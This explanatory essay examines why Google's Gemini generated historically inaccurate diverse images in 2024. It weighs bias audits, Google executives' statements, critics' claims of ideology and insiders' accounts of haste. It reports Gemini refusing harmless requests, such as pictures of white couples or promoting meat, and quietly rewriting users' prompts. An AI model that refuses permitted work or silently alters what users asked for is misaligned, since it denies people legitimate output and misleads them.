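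The models may be better at recognizing when group differences matter than these results suggest. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, first judge whether group differences were relevant and then decide the case. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. Zhang and colleagues think models default to equal treatment when asked to do both at once because it is easier.

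Their questions concern values, including affirmative action and cultural appropriation, so some readers will dispute which answers count as correct. Correcting a model's first judgment also did not always improve its final decision. Still, the approach resembles the fix that worked for DALL-E 3, where the system established the facts before it applied the diversity instruction. A rewriter built this way would check whether the year 1943 determines the soldier's appearance before it varied anything.

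### Later image models

Image models get history wrong even without any known diversity rule. For *Synthetic History* (2025), De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić generated 30,000 pictures with three open models, using prompts such as a person listening to music in the 18th century. Some results included headphones. For Stable Diffusion 3, automated checks flagged anachronisms in 20% of the 19th-century pictures and 25% of those set in the 1930s. The checks agreed with human judges 75% of the time.

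The three models generally drew too many white people, with some exceptions for subjects such as religion and farming. The comparison is rough, because the expected proportions were GPT-4o's estimates and the requests did not name a country. For buildings, *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) reports that five image systems averaged 42% accuracy on architectural styles and periods. Imagen 3, the model Google used when it brought back pictures of people, scored highest, at 52%.

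Poor handling of history can therefore explain why Imagen 2 would not have corrected an absurd description, but not why Gemini's errors were so consistently towards diversity. Without bias correction, image models mostly err by showing too little diversity.

Google's more recent models strongly favor white people when given neutral prompts. In January 2026, Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, known as Nano Banana. Four neutral requests, such as "a person, photorealistic", produced 1,600 pictures. Software classified 95.9% of the people as white and none as Black or Asian. About 94% were women. With OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, 96.9% of the people were white, and most were men.

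The racial figures may be too high. Balestri used the classifier DeepFace, which got the race wrong for 38% of faces in a small check by Huang and colleagues. FairFace was wrong for about 20%. Balestri's separate skin colour measurements also showed a wider range for Nano Banana than the racial labels did. But classification errors are unlikely to turn a balanced set of pictures into one with no Black people.

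A second audit supports this finding. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked three models for pictures of people with particular jobs, surnames and home towns. They made each of 150 requests 100 times and compared the results with US census data. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than the other two models did, but it was a cheap, fast version, so the result may not hold for Google's best models. Stable Diffusion shows a milder trend. The share of its pictures showing white people rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in version 3 Medium, according to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026).

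These audits do not settle whether Google still rewrites requests. Balestri used Google's service for developers, and the consumer app may add its own instructions. A system can also rewrite prompts to add detail without mentioning race. Balestri's figures do show that the developer service had no effective rule for varying the race of "a person". They also make it more likely that the racial variety in Gemini's 2024 images came from an added step, since Google's later models do not produce such variety by default. However, Imagen 2 could have differed from those models, and none of these studies tested it.

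None of this evidence shows why anyone at Google wanted the rule. The words on the king's sign would have been the same whether the rule came from an engineer correcting an image model that drew almost only white people, a manager who feared bad publicity, or an employee with a political aim.

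## What Google, its insiders and its critics said

Only people can explain why Google wanted the diversity rule, and few of those who have spoken publicly are ideal sources. Google's executives could find out what had happened, but they had an interest in defending the company. Most critics had only the images as evidence, and the employees who talked to reporters were often anonymous, aggrieved or not closely involved in the project.

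### Google's explanation

Prabhakar Raghavan gave Google's fullest account on 23 February 2024, the day after the pause. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, he wrote, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. He denied that Google had wanted either result, and wrote that a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have got one.

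Raghavan's account matches the two faults users had found, and he admits that Google added variety on purpose. But the account is too vague for an outsider to check. "Tuning" could mean retraining the image model, training a rewriter or editing a prompt. Raghavan did not say who approved the tuning, what Google tested before launch, or why the extra caution affected white couples but not Chinese or Black ones. "Over time" is also puzzling, because the feature was only three weeks old and a model's weights do not change unless somebody changes them. He may have meant that the caution grew during development, or that Google kept adding restrictions after launch.

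Raghavan also wrote that all language models sometimes make mistakes. That is true but irrelevant here, because a system that varies people's ethnicity on its makers' instructions is not making that kind of mistake. He had commercial reasons to present the problem as small, and near the top of the post he distinguished the Gemini app from Search, Google's most important product, and from the company's underlying models.

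Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote a memo to staff on 27 February, which Albergotti (2024) printed in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. Pichai conceded that some text and image responses had "offended our users and shown bias" but gave no cause. He promised new product guidelines, better launch processes, and more testing and red-teaming. These remedies suggest that he saw a failure in how Google approved products as well as in the software, although a chief executive under pressure might promise them anyway.

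Demis Hassabis, who leads the research division Google DeepMind, said at a trade fair in Barcelona on 26 February that Google had applied a "well-intended feature" too bluntly, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024). He hoped to restore pictures of people within a "couple of weeks", as Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* also reported. Restoring them took six months. Hassabis may have underestimated the fault, or Google may have decided to wait for its next image model and more thorough tests.

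Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said at an informal event in San Francisco that the company "definitely messed up" and blamed this mostly on a lack of thorough testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*. He said Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. He added that rival chatbots, including Grok, would give some answers that felt far left if people tested them deeply enough.

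Brin's admission about testing deserves more weight than his denial of intent, because the admission embarrassed the company. SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024) also gives it some support, relaying a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Google had held several internal reviews before it let Gemini draw people but had not tested every way the feature might go wrong. Although no company can test everything, a request for a Viking is an ordinary one.

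### Three claims inside "deliberate ideology"

Critics who called the pictures deliberate were not all making the same accusation. The phrase covers at least three claims:

- Google meant to vary the people in a picture when the request left their appearance open. Google admits this.
- Google meant to falsify history. Google denies this.
- Google's culture kept employees from objecting to a bad design. People who have worked there disagree with the company about this.

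Raghavan's examples of the policy were football players and someone walking a dog. Jack Krawczyk, the senior director who made Google's first apology, had said that Google would keep varying people in open-ended requests, according to Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. A critic can reasonably object to the policy itself, particularly if Google changed users' words without telling them. But the fact that Google added diversity on purpose does not show that it wanted images of Black Nazis.

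Stewart Baker, a lawyer and former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, had no inside knowledge of the project but made one of the bluntest accusations that Google acted on purpose. In *Google’s Gemini Tells Us Exactly What’s Wrong with Silicon Valley*, Baker (2024) called the pictures "entirely deliberate efforts" to give users what Google thought they should want. Yet he also blamed the pictures of "indigenous" founding fathers on a combination of "hubris and incompetence", and incompetence is an odd charge if Google got the pictures it wanted. His argument works better as a criticism of the policy of editing requests, which Google admits, than as a claim that Google set out to rewrite history.

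In From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism*, the writer Brian Chau tried to prove intent from Google's general technical report on the Gemini models. He found a "smoking gun" in a section on datasets about stereotypes. He thought these datasets were probably the direct cause of Gemini's refusal to draw white people.

The passage he quotes does not support this. In it, Google's researchers complain that their models already score close to 99% on most of the datasets, and that they need new ways to measure bias. Google was therefore using the datasets to test its models, which does not show what it trained them to do. The models tested were also the Gemini language models, not Imagen 2. The passage does show that Google's researchers were looking hard for stereotypes, and Wang and colleagues later found that a model can pass many such tests by ignoring group differences altogether.

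Chau also connected the report to President Biden's executive order on AI, but conceded that it might take legal or congressional action to reveal how far the administration was involved. His post ends with an appeal for donations to Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group.

*Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Elon Musk called Krawczyk a "big part of why Google's AI is so racist and sexist" after critics accused Krawczyk of a history of politically charged posts. Musk himself owned a competing chatbot. Such posts can reveal a manager's opinions, but not what he told his engineers to build.

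There are good reasons to doubt that anybody at Google wanted the images to misrepresent history. A picture of a Black soldier in a Nazi uniform does not flatter anyone, and Google withdrew the feature within days of the complaints. Albergotti wrote that, as he understood it, nobody at Google had set out to make the pope a woman or the Vikings Black. He did not identify his sources, but reporting hostile to Google also suggests this. Mike Solana of Pirate Wires said he heard from a flood of employees eager to talk, and none of those he quotes described an instruction to misrepresent the past.

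The pollster Nate Silver made a better argument, one that doesn't require anyone to have wanted the pictures. In a post that Ben Thompson quoted in his business newsletter Stratechery, Silver wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed" and that Vikings and ice hockey players were "the base case, not an edge case". He questioned how such a large company had approved something with such predictable results. If the people who approved it foresaw those results, they are responsible for them, whatever they intended. Whether they foresaw them depends on what employees knew before launch.

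### Warnings and fear inside Google

Solana's sources, who also described the rewriting pipeline, gave the most damaging testimony. People close to the project told him that somebody had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch, and that the team knew its diversity measures made even harmless results worse. If they are right, Google launched the feature with a fault it knew about. One of them estimated that the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on these measures.

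Solana did not report who gave the warning, when they gave it or whether they mentioned historical pictures. The last omission matters because a team could hear that its pictures of mechanics are too varied, decide to accept that, and still never think of German soldiers. Solana was openly contemptuous of Google's diversity policies, and employees who shared that contempt were probably more likely to contact him.

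Some of what Solana reported fits poorly with a deliberate plan, which makes it more credible coming from him. His sources could not name anyone responsible for the failure. They said teams rarely worked together and the Gemini team lost or ignored offers of help from elsewhere in Google. The Responsible AI team championed the diversity measures, while people close to the project thought the Trust and Safety team was pragmatic. Almost everyone he spoke to used the phrase "culture of fear", by which they meant fear of questioning diversity policy, of challenging any established process, and even of being noticed. Solana concluded that political zealots thrived at Google because nobody was in charge.

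Thompson changed his mind about the motive within a week. On 21 February, he wrote that the most generous explanation was that Google had timidly over-corrected its models for fear of bad press. Then users turned to Gemini's text answers. Lambert also thought these were more important than the images, which he had called a "red herring". Gemini would not help to promote meat or sell a goldfish, and it gave no clear answer on whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm. Thompson decided that a timid company would not express such opinions openly. He now blamed Google's culture, arguing that its search monopoly had protected employees from the consequences of telling users what to believe, much as the dominance of Windows had once kept Microsoft from taking the iPhone seriously. He wanted Google to remove the employees who were pursuing a political programme and the managers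 who had let them, possibly including Pichai.

A columnist in Hot Air's *Google's Problems Are Worse Than I Thought* (2024) had planned to argue that Google rushed out an immature model to keep up with ChatGPT, but dropped the idea after seeing Gemini's text answers. Ross Douthat, in The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), argued that "woke A.I." was a technical description, not an insult.

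The text answers are weaker evidence of conviction than these writers thought. Gemini's refusal to say whether Hitler was worse than a telecoms policy is the kind of evasion a frightened company would train into its chatbot. Other answers are harder to explain as caution. Douthat mentions a test by the journalist Tim Carney in which Gemini argued for having no children but would not argue for having a large family. A purely cautious system would have declined both requests or accepted both. But the slant could have come from the training text, as Dylan Patel suggested, without anyone at Google choosing it.

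Former employees described Google's culture to The Free Press. Block and Reingold (2024) reported in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* that engineers had to list the "DEI impact" (diversity, equity and inclusion) of even the smallest software fixes. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment arm Google Ventures from 2016 to 2019, said that Gemini's pictures had not surprised him at all. David Kiferbaum, a business manager who left in 2023, recalled pressure to recruit minorities after Google fired the engineer James Damore in 2017 over a memo criticising its diversity policies.

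"We were there" overstates how close these witnesses were to Gemini. Maguire left Google more than four years before Gemini generated its first image. He also had a grievance, believing that colleagues' demands about hiring threatened a promotion the firm had promised him. Google Ventures called his claims "baseless and factually inaccurate". Kiferbaum worked on the business side. The witness with the most relevant profession was an unnamed former researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, who said that a model is "just a series of decisions that humans have made", which is true whether those decisions were careless or political. Together, these accounts make it plausible that an employee who disliked the diversity rule would have kept quiet, but they do not show that anyone on the Gemini team did.

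### The case for a rushed launch

Dave Willner, who had recently been head of trust and safety at OpenAI, attributed the failure mainly to a lack of time and resources. He told Platformer that Google's intervention "wasn't exactly elegant" and that a better solution was possible but would take a lot of work. He said the staff responsible probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time they had. Willner had experience with this kind of work, since OpenAI had also added diversity to users' requests, but he was guessing about Google's schedule.

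Margaret Mitchell, the former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, blamed poor planning more than speed. In an essay for Time, she argued that developers should work through how people will use a system before they release it. Google had apparently planned for the risk that Gemini would show too many white people, a public-relations disaster that was easy to foresee, particularly for a company whose photo software had once labelled Black people as gorillas. It had not planned for historical pictures, and so applied one rule to every request. Mitchell guessed that the people who were good at foreseeing such uses had too little power.

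Mitchell was also defending her profession, which some critics blamed for the pictures, and Google had fired her. Still, she and Solana both thought that people who could have prevented the failure had no influence, although Mitchell meant ethics specialists and Solana meant frustrated engineers.

The best inside evidence of haste appeared a year later, in March 2025, when Wired published a history of Google's race to catch up with OpenAI. Wired interviewed more than 50 current and former employees for it, according to Quartz. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarises Wired's findings on the image generator. Employees who tested an uncensored version asked for more time to fix problems, such as the word "rapist" tending to produce dark-skinned people. They also urged the product team to block pictures of people altogether,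 but Google launched the feature without doing so.

This testimony supports the charge of haste, but the testers were worried that the image model could produce vicious stereotypes, the opposite of the fault that made Gemini notorious. Google therefore had a practical reason to correct the model strongly, and Android Authority suggests that it then went too far. If engineers strengthened the correction shortly before launch, they would have had little time to look for side effects, but the summary does not establish when they made the change.

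Other accounts of haste mostly concern an earlier product, Bard, in 2023. In Fox News' *How a ‘code red’ meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, an anonymous former senior employee said that internal reviewers had judged the chatbot unsafe, and that a director, Jen Gennai, edited their findings before passing them to Google's leaders. Gennai defended her decision, saying the product was only a preview. Google replied in Wired that no team with a say over Bard's launch had recommended against it, but that reply does not address the image testers' story.

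The Fox source also said that Google had stopped caring about fairness to catch up with ChatGPT, while Solana's source said the Gemini team spent half its engineering hours on diversity. Both could be right if Google neglected the subject in 2023 and over-corrected by 2024, or if the sources were describing different teams. According to the Fox source, product teams could also refuse tests that the fairness reviewers requested, because the two groups worked under different leaders. This might explain how the accounts fit together, since a team could put great effort into its own diversity measures without letting anyone else check them.

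Critics of Google's culture have a good answer to the explanation that Google rushed the launch. Haste can explain why a team misses a fault, but not why so many of the faults ran in one direction. Typing "Viking" and looking at the result also takes little time. If Google really held several reviews, it is hard to believe that nobody tried something similar, and a lack of time would not explain why an employee who saw the result would say nothing.

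Defenders of the rushed-launch explanation can reply that the direction of the errors came from the problem Google was trying to fix. Image models draw mostly white people by default, so a crude correction will err the other way, whatever the politics of the person who wrote it. OpenAI used the same kind of correction without Google's management or its search monopoly. This reply accounts well for the soldiers and popes but less well for the refusals, because haste alone does not explain why a rule against choosing people by race would apply only to white couples.

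The two explanations are also compatible. A hurried team tests first for the failures it most fears, and its culture affects which failures it fears. Pichai's later changes would fit either explanation. In April 2024, he announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google was moving its Responsible AI researchers closer to the teams that build models and standardising the launch requirements for AI features. He also told employees that the company was not a place to "debate politics". He did not mention Gemini's pictures, and presented the changes mainly as a way to work faster.

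### The incident in US policy

President Trump adopted a version of the critics' explanation in an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Without naming Google, he cited a major AI model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. He attributed this to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. This explanation implies that Google knowingly traded accuracy for diversity, which Google denies, and the order offers no evidence for it. The order also blames the model's training, while most of the public evidence points to rewritten prompts as the cause.

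The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It lets vendors show neutrality by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results instead of weights. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their language model contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026.
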